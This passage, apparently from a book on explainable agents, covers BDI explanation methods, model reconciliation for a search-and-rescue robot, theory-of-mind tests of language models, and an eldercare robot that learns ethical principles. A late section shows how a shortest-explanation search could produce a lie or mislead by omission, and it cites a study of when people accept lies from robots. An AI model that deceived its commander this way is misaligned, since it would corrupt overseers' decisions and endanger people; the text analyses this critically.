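If Ann is in, the result depends on how finely the designer grades the coffee. The description of Jo distinguishes only coffee from coffee-like substances, so the office and the shop tie on quality, and the office is the better choice because it is free. But the tree grades the office coffee as good and the shop coffee as very good, and an agent that applied those grades strictly would go to the shop whenever Jo had money. Winikoff and colleagues let this preference depend on the context, such as how much money Jo has.

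The method of choosing plans by values goes back to 2017, when Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, described a robot that orders meals for an elderly person. It weighs four values: what the user desires, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The robot picks the plan that minimises

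Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

where S(v) is the level the plan would lead to and sal(v, g) is how much the value matters for the goal g. A value above its target adds nothing to the sum, and a large shortfall counts for much more than a small one. Cranefield's team expected values to make explanation simpler, since concern for health could explain both what a person eats and why they walk to the shop to get it. They left the explanations themselves to future work.

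### How the program finds its reasons

To answer "why did you do A?", the coffee agent's program needs the goal tree and the trace, a record of the actions the agent has performed. If A is not in the trace, the program reports that the question makes no sense. Otherwise, it works through the tree and collects reasons.

The program first adds beliefs, including the preconditions that had to hold for the agent to reach and perform A. For each choice along the way, it adds the condition that made the chosen option available and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. If the agent did not take an available option, the program adds a valuing, which states that the agent preferred the chosen option to that one.

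The program then adds the desire that A served, which it finds among the goals above A in the tree. It skips the OR goals, because "I wanted shop coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". If A made a later action possible, the program adds that link ("I needed to pay in order to get the coffee"). Finally, it mentions any option the agent tried without success.

Suppose all three options are available, Jo is near the shop, and the agent buys coffee there. A user asks why it paid. The table gives the agent's answer and shows how it changes with the circumstances. The wording is slightly smoother than the program's.

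| Circumstances | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Quality matters most | I had money. The shop has the best coffee, and quality is the most important attribute. I needed to pay in order to get the coffee. I wanted shop coffee. |
| The same, but Ann is out | The agent adds that Ann was not in her office, and compares the shop only with the kitchen. |
| Quality and price matter equally, and distance matters less | The second sentence becomes: the shop is better on quality and distance than the office and the kitchen. |

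If the agent chooses the office but arrives after Ann has left for a meeting, it goes to the shop. When asked why, it says that it has money, prefers good coffee to bad, and tried but failed to get pod coffee.

These explanations are faithful as long as the agent actually uses the tree to choose its actions. They can still rest on a false belief, as in ShopWorld. If Ann was in her office all along, Jo can at least see from the answer which belief to correct.

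The answer in the last row of the table is less satisfactory. The agent mentions only the attributes on which the shop is better, even though the shop is the most expensive option and price matters as much as quality in that case. The program has another sentence pattern that includes a drawback, so an agent that picks the kitchen can say it did so despite the poorer coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

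### Which reasons people preferred

In a first survey, Winikoff and colleagues described the coffee scenario to 109 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of three groups was told about a different choice of coffee, and everyone ranked five explanations. Participants ranked highest the explanation that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that gave a concrete valuing, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Explanations that gave only beliefs, or the goal plus the beliefs that made the action possible, did worse. A vague valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available", came last except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where it was a good explanation.

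*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different scenario. Participants, many of them students, imagined that a phone assistant called SAM unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home when they usually walk or cycle. They again ranked five explanations, each combining different beliefs, desires, valuings and links. The explanation with only valuings and beliefs ranked first. The one with all four elements and the one with only valuings came next, with no significant difference between them, and the two without valuings came last. The study also used a statistical model of the rankings to estimate what each element contributed.

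| Element | Change in the odds that participants preferred an explanation containing it |
|---|---|
| Valuing | +1,002.3% |
| Belief | +127% |
| Desire | +71.6% |
| Link | −68.65% |

A valuing thus multiplied the odds by about eleven. The scenario may account for part of this effect. SAM's beliefs explained why the user could not cycle (there was no bicycle), but only the valuing (that the bus was quicker) explained why the user should not walk. Participants may have liked the valuing because it answered their question. The result for links is even weaker, because only one explanation contained a link and it was also the longest.

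Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that explanations with a single element are too short, because the highest-ranked explanation was longer than the two that gave only valuings or only beliefs. But adding desires to beliefs made no significant difference to the ranking, so length did not help by itself.

They criticise earlier work for using single elements, including a 2017 study by Frank Kaptein, Joost Broekens and colleagues, *Personalised self-explanation by robots*. In that study, a Nao robot programmed as a BDI agent performed actions meant to help people manage type 1 diabetes, and explained each action by either a goal or a belief. For example, a robot that proposes a quiz about food could say that it wants the child to learn to count carbohydrates, or that it thinks the child has not practised lately. Among the 19 children and 19 adults who took part, the adults were significantly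 more inclined than the children to prefer goals. This suggests that a robot in a clinic might explain the same action differently to a child and to a parent. However, the groups were small, and participants chose only between a goal and a belief, so the study cannot show whether they would have preferred both together, or a valuing.

### Answering "why this rather than that?"

A full list of reasons can be long even for a trivial action. Suppose the agent takes Jo's own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Ann is out, Jo has money, and a colleague's card was available too. If someone asks why the agent took Jo's card, the program produces six reasons:

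- it wanted kitchen coffee
- Jo had his own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred Jo's card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

Someone who asks only why the agent did not borrow a card doesn't need most of these reasons. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) therefore uses the "rather than" part of a question to filter them. The program finds the lowest point in the tree where the path to the actual action splits from the path to the alternative. It drops the goals and conditions that both paths share, along with reasons that concern choices higher up, such as the choice between kitchen and shop. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that a person who asks about this action found the earlier ones unsurprising. The remaining two reasons are that Jo had his own card and that the agent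 preferred using it.

If the user asks only "why?", the answer is longer because the program gives every reason relevant to at least one possible alternative to the action. It still leaves out reasons relevant to none of them.

In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive questions made explanations significantly shorter. Winikoff also ran a study with people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and that these answers raised trust and perceived understanding. Surprisingly, giving an explanation at all had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. The earlier surveys could not have detected this because they only compared explanations with each other.

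*Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, uses a program's logs to answer contrastive questions. In their example, a household robot orders beer online and its owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. The method finds the plan that would have fetched a beer, compares its conditions with those of the plan the robot used, and identifies that fetching required beer to be in the fridge. It then searches the log for the last event that made this condition false, which is when the robot reached the fridge and found no beer. Unlike Winikoff's method, which would give only the missing belief, this one also shows when the robot lost it.

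Davies and Esfandiari tested their method on three small programs but not on users. If two plans were possible, the method cannot always explain why the robot preferred one, because the log may not record the reason. The coffee agent uses its valuings to explain such preferences.

### Choosing reasons by the listener's values

Some of a robot's reasons may also be private. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Bella, who comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic. The risk of infection there is low, and masks give her eczema. Bella and her colleague Alice both care about health, so Bella mentions only the low risk and doesn't tell Alice about her skin condition.

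Their framework, Exanna, does this for software agents. An agent learns if-then rules for what to do, for example that it need not wear a mask if there is no risk and it is with a colleague. To explain an action, the agent collects the conditions of the rules that led to that action. It then removes each private condition that is unrelated to its own values or the listener's. For instance, two agents who both care about freedom would not mention infection risk to each other.

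Tzeng and colleagues tested Exanna in a simulation of 200 agents, half of whom valued only health and half only freedom. The agents met at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and judged each other's reasons. The researchers compared Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and with agents that shared all the conditions of their rules.

| Measure (mean) | Share everything | Share all rule conditions | Exanna |
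|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain in acceptance is only two percentage points. The gain in privacy is almost guaranteed, because only Exanna deliberately withholds private information. The simulation had no human participants, and its agents could identify one another's values, which a robot meeting a stranger could not do.

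An explanation that leaves out some reasons can mislead even if the reasons it gives are true. If Bella's eczema would make her refuse a mask even when the risk was high, and her explanation leaves this out, Alice will wrongly expect her to wear one when infections rise. Exanna removes a condition when it is private and unrelated to anyone's values, without checking whether the listener would need it to predict what the agent does next. A home robot that used this method would need to make that check or say that it was withholding other reasons.

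### When two people remember events differently

A short answer can also fail because the listener has a different account of what happened. A colleague who saw Ann at her desk at ten o'clock will not be satisfied with "Ann was not in her office". Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, treat explanation as a search for where two such accounts differ. Each speaker has a record of what the agent perceived, believed, planned and did. They question each other about the agent's actions, then the plans behind those actions, then the beliefs behind those plans, until they find a difference.

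In one of their examples, a planetary rover stops halfway to its sampling site, and the user asks why it did not drive on. The rover asks why the user expected it to. The user cites a plan with three conditions: the rover was at the halfway point, it had the goal of reaching the site, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but not the third. When the user asks why, the rover replies that it had perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. The user now knows which of their assumptions was wrong, without hearing everything else the rover believed.

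Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to its source, which may be something only one side perceived, a plan only one side knows about, or a difference in how they prioritize two plans. A dialogue that ends at a difference in priorities does not explain why either side ranks the plans as it does. A valuing could provide that kind of explanation.

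The proofs assume that both speakers reason correctly from their records, but people forget things and overlook rules. In the demonstrations, the "human" was a second program. Dennis and Oren chose compact dialogues to publish, because many others contained digressions that would seem pointless to a person. They then added a strategy in which speakers ask "why?" only about points they disagree on.

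### Adding norms to the tree

The coffee agent has preferences but no norms. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff and colleagues add norms by turning each one into a small goal tree. Their example is an agent travelling to work, which must have a ticket on public transport or risk a fine. The norm's tree has one plan for complying (buy a ticket), one for violating (do nothing) and one for cases where the norm does not apply. Plans have valuings where relevant, so the agent can weigh the norm alongside its other considerations.

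In the published example, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine costs 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket's cost by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good. It buys the ticket when the factor is 0.5, because the ticket then counts as 0.5, but knowingly travels without one when the factor is 2 and the ticket counts as 2. If driving is cheap enough, the agent drives instead. The plan to travel without a ticket also includes "reputation loss" among its valuings, but this has no effect because the preferences in the example compare only speed and cost, adjusted for sustainability and public good.

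In ShopWorld, the rule against stealing had strict priority over saving money. Here the norm works more like a price, which the agent weighs against other considerations. That may suit a bus ticket, but designers would have to be much more careful with norms about safety or consent. The researchers leave explanation to future work, and suggest an agent might say that it walked to avoid a fine for travelling without a ticket. An agent that dodged the fare could faithfully explain that the expected fine seemed cheaper than the ticket, though few passengers would accept this as a justification.

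### Writing it all by hand

Somebody has to write the plans, conditions, valuings and preferences for all these agents. That is easy for three kinds of coffee, but a household robot would need far more. Even the small meal example from 2017 produced a problem with 194 variables and 370 constraints. A standard solver handled it in about a quarter of a second, so computing time was less of a concern than the designer's time. The designer had to decide, for instance, that walking to the pizza shop adds 4 points to health and that eating the pizza takes away 5. Cranefield and colleagues left open whether the approach would scale.

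Norms add more work because the designer has to find every place in the plans where a norm applies. Winikoff and colleagues say that a program could find these places if it had more information about the effects of the agent's actions, but they doubt that supplying this information would be worth the effort. But they show that later changes can be small. To cover passengers with concession tickets, they added one tree and changed only the link to it and the definition of a passenger.

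The usual reply is that people can inspect what other people have written. Davies and Esfandiari point out that a BDI program has explicit decision points, where a reader can see which plans were available and what ruled the others out. Dennis and Oren are more doubtful, saying that low-level plans are often too detailed to understand easily and may take as much effort to read as any other program.

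Cranefield's team give the effect of each meal on each value, so anyone can check the meal robot's choice. They report that pizza from a local shop is the best choice when the four values have equal salience, every target is 100, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. But by the printed formula, in which lower scores are better, the local pizza scores about 9,521 and a frozen meal 6,554. The robot should therefore have served the frozen meal, so either the formula or one of the numbers must contain a mistake.

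A reader can find this kind of error because everything the robot weighs is written in its program. Reading the program is less helpful for judging whether the numbers suit the person the robot serves. The coffee agent's program puts quality before money, but only Jo knows whether he wants that.

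## A rescue robot that explains by correcting what a person believes

The coffee agent gives everyone the same reasons. Dennis and Oren's rover can find where it and its user disagree, but only by exchanging questions until the difference turns up. A group at Arizona State University proposed that a robot should keep an estimate of what its listener believes, work out which of those beliefs make its plan look wrong, and correct them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, and contrast it with the "soliloquy" of a planner that explains itself only in terms of its own model.

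The group's usual example is search and rescue. A robot drives through a building after an earthquake, while a human commander outside directs the operation using a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some passages, and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot knows about these changes but the commander doesn't, so a sensible route can look absurd to her.

### Finding the smallest correction

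The robot plans with a model M_R, which contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with their conditions, effects and costs. It also has M_H, its estimate of what the commander thinks that model is. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that cannot work in a model has infinite cost there. The robot chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R). The plan needs explaining if it looks suboptimal to the commander, that is, if C(π, M_H) > C\*(M_H).

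An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H. Each correction adds or removes one fact and has to agree with M_R. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model:

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

A minimal complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. Suppose the building has three corridors that lead to a victim.

| Corridor | Cost when clear | Robot's map | Commander's map |
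|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Blocked | Clear |
| B | 8 | Clear | Clear |
| C | 12 | Blocked | Clear |

The robot takes B, which is 3 worse than A on the commander's map. If the robot tells her that A is blocked, B becomes the best route on her map too, at 8 compared with 12 for C (lower is better). The robot doesn't need to mention the rubble in C, because B is better even when C is clear. It can also leave out a fallen wall in a storeroom at the other end of the building. If C were 6 when clear, however, the robot would have to mention the blockages in both A and C.

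A robot could instead report every difference between the maps, which would always work but could overwhelm a busy commander. It could also report only the differences that concern the actions in its plan, but the commander would learn nothing in this example because both maps show B correctly and there are no such differences to report.

The ShopWorld robot compared its plan with one counterfactual plan, chosen to fit the question. A complete explanation shows that the robot's plan is at least as good as every alternative in the person's corrected model. In the corridor example, the explanation is also faithful, because the robot would have taken corridor A if it had been clear.

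Several explanations can be equally small, but people may still prefer some to others. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

To find a minimal explanation, the program starts from M_H and changes one fact at a time to match M_R. After each change, it recalculates the best plan, and it stops when the robot's plan is optimal. Ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, so the search can be slow. On one problem about stacking blocks, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three facts and almost two hours when they differed in ten. How much a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the problem. Out of ten differences, it included two or three in the block problems and one or two in problems about a planetary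 rover. In delivery problems with five differences, it included four or all five.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the listener learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A user who knows none of this may wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and telling her that driving requires it is enough. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she will think the robot has forgotten a step. A monotonic explanation remains complete even if she later learns of other differences between her beliefs and the robot's model. Here, that means telling her that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

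### Doing what the commander expects

The robot could avoid having to explain itself by doing what the commander expects, which researchers call explicable planning. Suppose it could force its way through the rubble in corridor A at a total cost of 14, and the commander sees only its route on her map. She expects it to take A, so it has nothing to explain, but the total cost is 6 higher than if it took B.

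Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that weighs the two options. It considers plans that are optimal in the commander's model after any corrections, and minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C\*(M_R))

where |E| is the number of corrections and α is the weight the designer gives to the robot's extra cost. In the corridor example, taking B scores 1, for one correction and no extra cost. Forcing a way through A scores 6α. The robot therefore chooses A only if α is below 1/6, for example because its radio link is so poor that sending even one correction is expensive.

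The researchers demonstrated the planner on a Fetch robot whose commander expected it to take a route that no longer existed. With a low α, the robot kept as close as it could to the commander's expectations by clearing rubble from another corridor, but it still had to give one correction. With a high α, it took a shortcut through a collapsed wall and gave three corrections.

The formula omits a risk to other people. If the robot forces its way through A without comment, the commander still thinks the corridor is clear and may send a rescuer down it.

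### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title as the original paper, reports two studies that tested the method with mock rescue maps.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. Each saw the true map and a teammate's faulty one, and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the faulty map. Twelve participants were asked only to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. The study shows that people can find such explanations, but not that they would choose them unprompted, because the second instruction nearly defines a minimal explanation. Participants were more convinced that corrections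 were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared how efficient different routes were.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander in a game with 12 maps and judged whether each of the robot's plans was optimal or merely workable. A correct answer earned them 50 points, a wrong one lost them 20, and asking for an explanation lost them 5. If they asked about an optimal plan, they were randomly shown a minimal explanation, a full list of differences, or a list of only the differences that concerned the plan's own actions.

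People who asked for explanations mostly judged the plans correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But the reported success rates cover only people who asked, so they do not show how well people judged the same plans without explanations. Also, the correct answer after a minimal or full explanation was always "optimal", so somebody who always gave that answer would have done well. Better evidence comes from five maps on which the partial list could not prove that the plan was optimal, which participants generally recognised.

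The study also measured what the robot gave up by acting as people expected.

| Plan | Mean number of corrections | Mean cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expected | None | 16 |

Participants asked for explanations less often when the robot did what they expected, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. (These rates come from 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each should have produced only 324.) Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the fact that people aren't perfect planners. The second reason is a problem for the theory, which assumes that a listener with the right facts can work out the best plan. Somebody who can't easily compare B with C may need to be told how they compare, as well as that A is blocked. Some participants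 also asked much more readily than others, so it might be better for a robot to learn α separately for each person.

### Inferring what someone wants

In these experiments, the robot had the listener's map. In a real building, it would have to estimate what people believe and want. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) points to Bayesian Theory of Mind, an approach by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. Its basic step is to use Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions.

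Suppose a rescuer inside the building is heading for either the stairwell or the laboratory, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. At a junction, she turns left. The robot's model says that someone going to the stairwell would do this with probability 0.8, and someone going to the laboratory with probability 0.2. The probability that she is going to the stairwell is now

P(stairwell | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

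If she makes another left turn with the same probabilities, and the turns are independent once her goal is fixed, the figure rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the robot had initially given the stairwell a probability of 0.1, the first left turn would have raised it to about 0.31.

The calculation can go wrong if the rescuer has a false belief. She may have turned left because she mistakenly thinks the laboratory is there, so the robot has to consider her beliefs along with her goals. *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, by Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, describes a robot that does this when a teammate acts unexpectedly. The robot simulates several versions of the teammate, each with different knowledge or beliefs, and picks the most likely cause of the action.

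A robot can also reason in the other direction, from beliefs and intentions to actions. In *Coordination in human robot teams using mental modeling*, the robot turns what a teammate believes and intends into a planning problem and solves it to predict what the teammate will do. It then plans its own actions around that prediction.

### Recording what someone has seen

To track false beliefs, a robot can keep a separate record of each person's beliefs and update it only when that person could see a change or somebody told them about it. The table shows what this would mean for the rescuer.

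| Event | Robot's belief about corridor A | Robot's record of the rescuer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| They go through A together | Clear | Clear |
| She leaves, and the ceiling falls in | Blocked | Clear |
| She heads for A, and the robot warns her | Blocked | Blocked |

*An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) applied this idea to robots that do joint tasks with people. The plan for such a task is a partly ordered set of actions for the person and the robot. *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) describes how the robot estimates what each partner knows about the goal, the plan and the surroundings. It uses these estimates to decide what to tell people, for instance before they act or when they are about to make a mistake. A partner may need to know that the robot has finished a step, even if they can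 see every object in the room. Devin tested the complete system in simulation and in a user study with real robots.

That robot responds to false beliefs while the task is under way, whereas Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) try to predict them during planning. Their planner accounts for what people will be able to observe during the task. For example, a rescuer who enters a corridor will see any rubble there, but a room that the robot has searched may look the same as one it hasn't, so the robot could plan to tell her that it has searched the room. *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation* describes later work in which the robot also plans around being unable to control what a person will do.

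A robot can correct a person's belief without using words. *Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021) summarises a model by Hellström and Bensch in which a robot communicates to reduce the difference between its actual state of mind and what a person believes that state to be. For example, a robot that stops for an obstacle might flash a red light at a bystander who expects it to keep moving.

### Asking a language model what the person thinks

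Writing a model of each listener by hand takes a lot of work, and a language model might supply one with less effort. In *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati asked language models how a human observer would perceive a robot's behaviour, including whether it would match the observer's expectations. The models did very well at first, but small or irrelevant changes to the descriptions they were given altered their answers.

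Researchers have found a similar pattern with written stories. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that language models failed trivially altered versions of such tasks. But a 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* reported that language models matched adults on higher-order tasks, which ask what one person thinks another person believes. The models that failed are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. High scores on stories are also limited evidence about robots, because a robot has to notice for itself that Sally has left the room, which a model reading the story is told.

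More recent tests come closer to what a robot would have to do. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) evaluates theory of mind in models that handle both images and text. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tests models with epistemic Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice people can converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to make it. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) uses interactive evaluations, since a model that scores better on a test may not be more helpful to its user.

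*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether language models can lead someone to a particular belief by planning and acting, as well as by talking. The rescue robot does something very similar when it corrects the commander's map. A robot with this ability could also give her a false belief.

### If the estimate is wrong

One objection to model reconciliation is that the robot has to guess what the person believes. If the robot wrongly thinks the commander knows about a blockage, its explanation may leave out the one fact she needs.

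The robot can allow for this by considering several possible models of her. Suppose corridor C would cost 6 when clear, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she already knows it is blocked. Telling her only about A has a 70% chance of being enough. Telling her about both A and C will work in either case, though it may repeat something she knows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by members of the Arizona group, treats an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the human models for which it works. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also represents the listener's beliefs with a probability distribution. If the robot is too uncertain to choose, it can ask her what she knows or send the whole map.

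These methods account for uncertainty about the listener, but they generally treat the robot's own model as correct. A robot that mistakes a cloud of dust for rubble would wrongly correct a commander who was right. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the person could reject an explanation and get the robot to update its model, but their algorithm searches only from the person's model towards the robot's.

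### When a false statement would be shorter

The same mathematics can also produce a lie. Suppose again that C would cost 6, so the robot has to tell the commander that both A and C are blocked. If both corridors start at the east door, the robot could falsely say that this door is blocked. A program that looked only for the shortest explanation would choose this lie, because it would make B optimal on her map with one correction instead of two.

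The original method excludes it because every correction must agree with M_R. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people about a similar false claim, that a door was blocked, and found that they were more accepting of it when the listener was a robot.

They also asked about the statement that the left and right parts of the building were not connected on the upper part of the map. This was true, but the speaker had not used it in planning. Among those asked about two human teammates, only 15% objected. The statement is strictly a rationalisation, but a mild one, because it summarises the blocked passages that determined the route.

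The requirement that corrections be true is easy to keep, since it is part of the search and a designer can check for it. But a robot that meets it can still mislead people by omission, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* discusses alongside outright lies. In the first corridor example, the minimal explanation left the commander believing that C was clear. This did not matter for judging the robot's route, but it would matter if she were about to send a rescuer through C. The robot would need to use its estimate of her intentions to know that it should mention the second blockage.

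A designer might still want to allow a lie in an emergency, when a shorter message could save time. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with doctors who withhold bad news for the patient's good, a practice they say has lost much of its support among doctors and patients. They also ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor won't tell the whole truth. The commander would be in a similar position if she approved route B because the robot had falsely told her that a door was blocked. She might also send the next team the long way round to avoid that door.

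## An eldercare robot that learns an ethical principle from cases

In the earlier cases, designers decided by hand how much each consideration should count. ShopWorld's designers ranked the rule against theft above the rule about shopping, and somebody graded the coffee in Ann's office. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the engineer Vincent Berenz tried to get a robot's priorities from ethicists instead. The ethicists say which of two actions is better in particular cases, and a program generalises their answers into a principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a robot built this way, both in simulation and on a Nao.

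### Six actions and seven duties

The robot looks after one elderly person. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list the six things it can do:

- charge its battery
- remind the patient that it is time for a medicine, and fetch it
- engage a patient who has not moved for some time
- warn a patient who refuses medicine or does not respond that it will notify an overseer
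- notify the overseer if the warning gets no positive response
- seek a task, which means returning to a waiting position when nothing needs doing

It scores each action on seven duties: honouring commitments, maintaining its own readiness, minimising harm to the patient, maximising good to the patient, minimising non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing persistent immobility. A score of 2 means the action satisfies the duty a lot, −2 means it violates the duty a lot, and 0 means it does neither.

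These are prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that are binding unless another duty outweighs them. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, chose Ross's approach because theories with a single duty, such as utilitarianism, run into exceptions. But the approach gives programmers no rule for deciding which duty takes priority. Its defenders say the answer is obvious in particular cases, so the Andersons collect such cases and try to learn the rule from them.

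To score its actions, the robot first reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, turns these into seven scores for each action. A program built the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied.

An earlier Nao prototype instead calculated its scores from figures that an overseer entered. These were the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and similar figures for the expected benefit. The program adjusted the scores as the hours passed, so a late dose gradually became more urgent.

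### From verdicts to a principle

The learning program, GenEth, uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the Andersons used the same technique in their earlier systems MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds patients to take medicine.

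*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) shows the learning step by step for a car that can take control from its driver. Each case consists of two actions and a verdict on which is preferable. The program subtracts the worse action's score on each duty from the better action's score. The table shows two of the paper's cases, leaving out a duty to prevent collisions, on which the actions score the same.

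| Situation | Preferable action | Difference on staying in lane | Difference on driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 2 | −2 |

Each case also yields a negative example with the signs reversed, (0, −2) and (−2, 2), which the principle must reject. The program learns as follows:

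1. It starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2). This principle accepts everything, so every action counts as preferable to every other.
2. After the first case, it raises the bound on autonomy to −1. That excludes (0, −2) and still accepts (0, 2).
3. The second case breaks this rule, which wrongly accepts (−2, 2). The program raises the bound on staying in lane to −1 as well.
4. The rule now rejects both negative examples, but it also rejects (2, −2), which it should accept. The program therefore adds another clause and raises its bounds until it accepts only what it should. This clause requires a difference of at least 1 on staying in lane.

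Under the principle learned from two cases, one action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on either duty. The program tightens these limits only as far as the cases require, so the principle also applies to situations that nobody has judged.

Sometimes two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are right, the scores must be missing a relevant difference between the cases. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist then has to add a duty or widen a scale. For example, the scale for harm originally ran from −1 to 1. The ethicist widened it to run from −2 to 2 to handle a case in which a driver is about to hit a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

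Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives a principle that GenEth learned about patients who refuse medicine. Notifying the overseer against the patient's wishes is two degrees worse for autonomy. The principle permits it only if notifying is at least one degree better for preventing harm or at least three degrees better for benefit.

### Reminding the patient or recharging

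The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, show the scores for the robot's six actions at a moment when it chooses to remind the patient. All six score 0 on the three duties left out of the table.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good to patient | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
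| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The slides give only the result, but the ten clauses that Liao and colleagues print for this robot show how it could come about. With the seven duties in the order listed earlier, the scores for reminding minus those for charging are

(1, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) − (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) = (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

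Clause 8 has the lower bounds (1, −3, 0, −2, −4, −4, 0). Every number in the difference is at least as large as its bound, so reminding is preferable to charging. The clause makes one action preferable to another if it is at least one degree better on honouring commitments, at most three degrees worse on readiness, at most two degrees worse on good to the patient, and no worse on harm or immobility. The bounds of −4 set no limit, because scores between −2 and 2 can't differ by more than 4.

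No clause ranks charging above reminding, because charging is two degrees worse on commitments and none of the ten clauses allows a gap that large. Clause 8 also ranks reminding above the other four actions. The robot sorts the actions with an ordinary sorting routine, using the principle to compare them. Reminding comes first, so the robot does it. It can repeat this procedure about ten times a second.

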